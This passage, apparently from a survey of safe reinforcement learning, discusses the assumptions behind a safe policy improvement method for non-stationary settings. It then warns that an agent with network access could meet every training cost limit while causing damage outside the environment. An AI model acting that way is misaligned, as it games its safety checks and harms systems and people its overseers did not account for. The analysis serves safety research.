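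*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) uses confidence intervals on future performance to decide whether a new policy can replace a safe one. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's actions don't cause the change. For a robot, a rack moved overnight may violate the first assumption, and brakes that wear out from use violate the second.

### Harm outside the training environment

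Several methods in earlier sections allow unsafe behaviour during some or all of training because they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled environment. This assumption can hold for a physics simulator with no connection to other systems, but it is less certain for an agent that can run commands on a networked computer. If the cost function records only events inside the training environment, the agent can stay within every limit while doing damage elsewhere.
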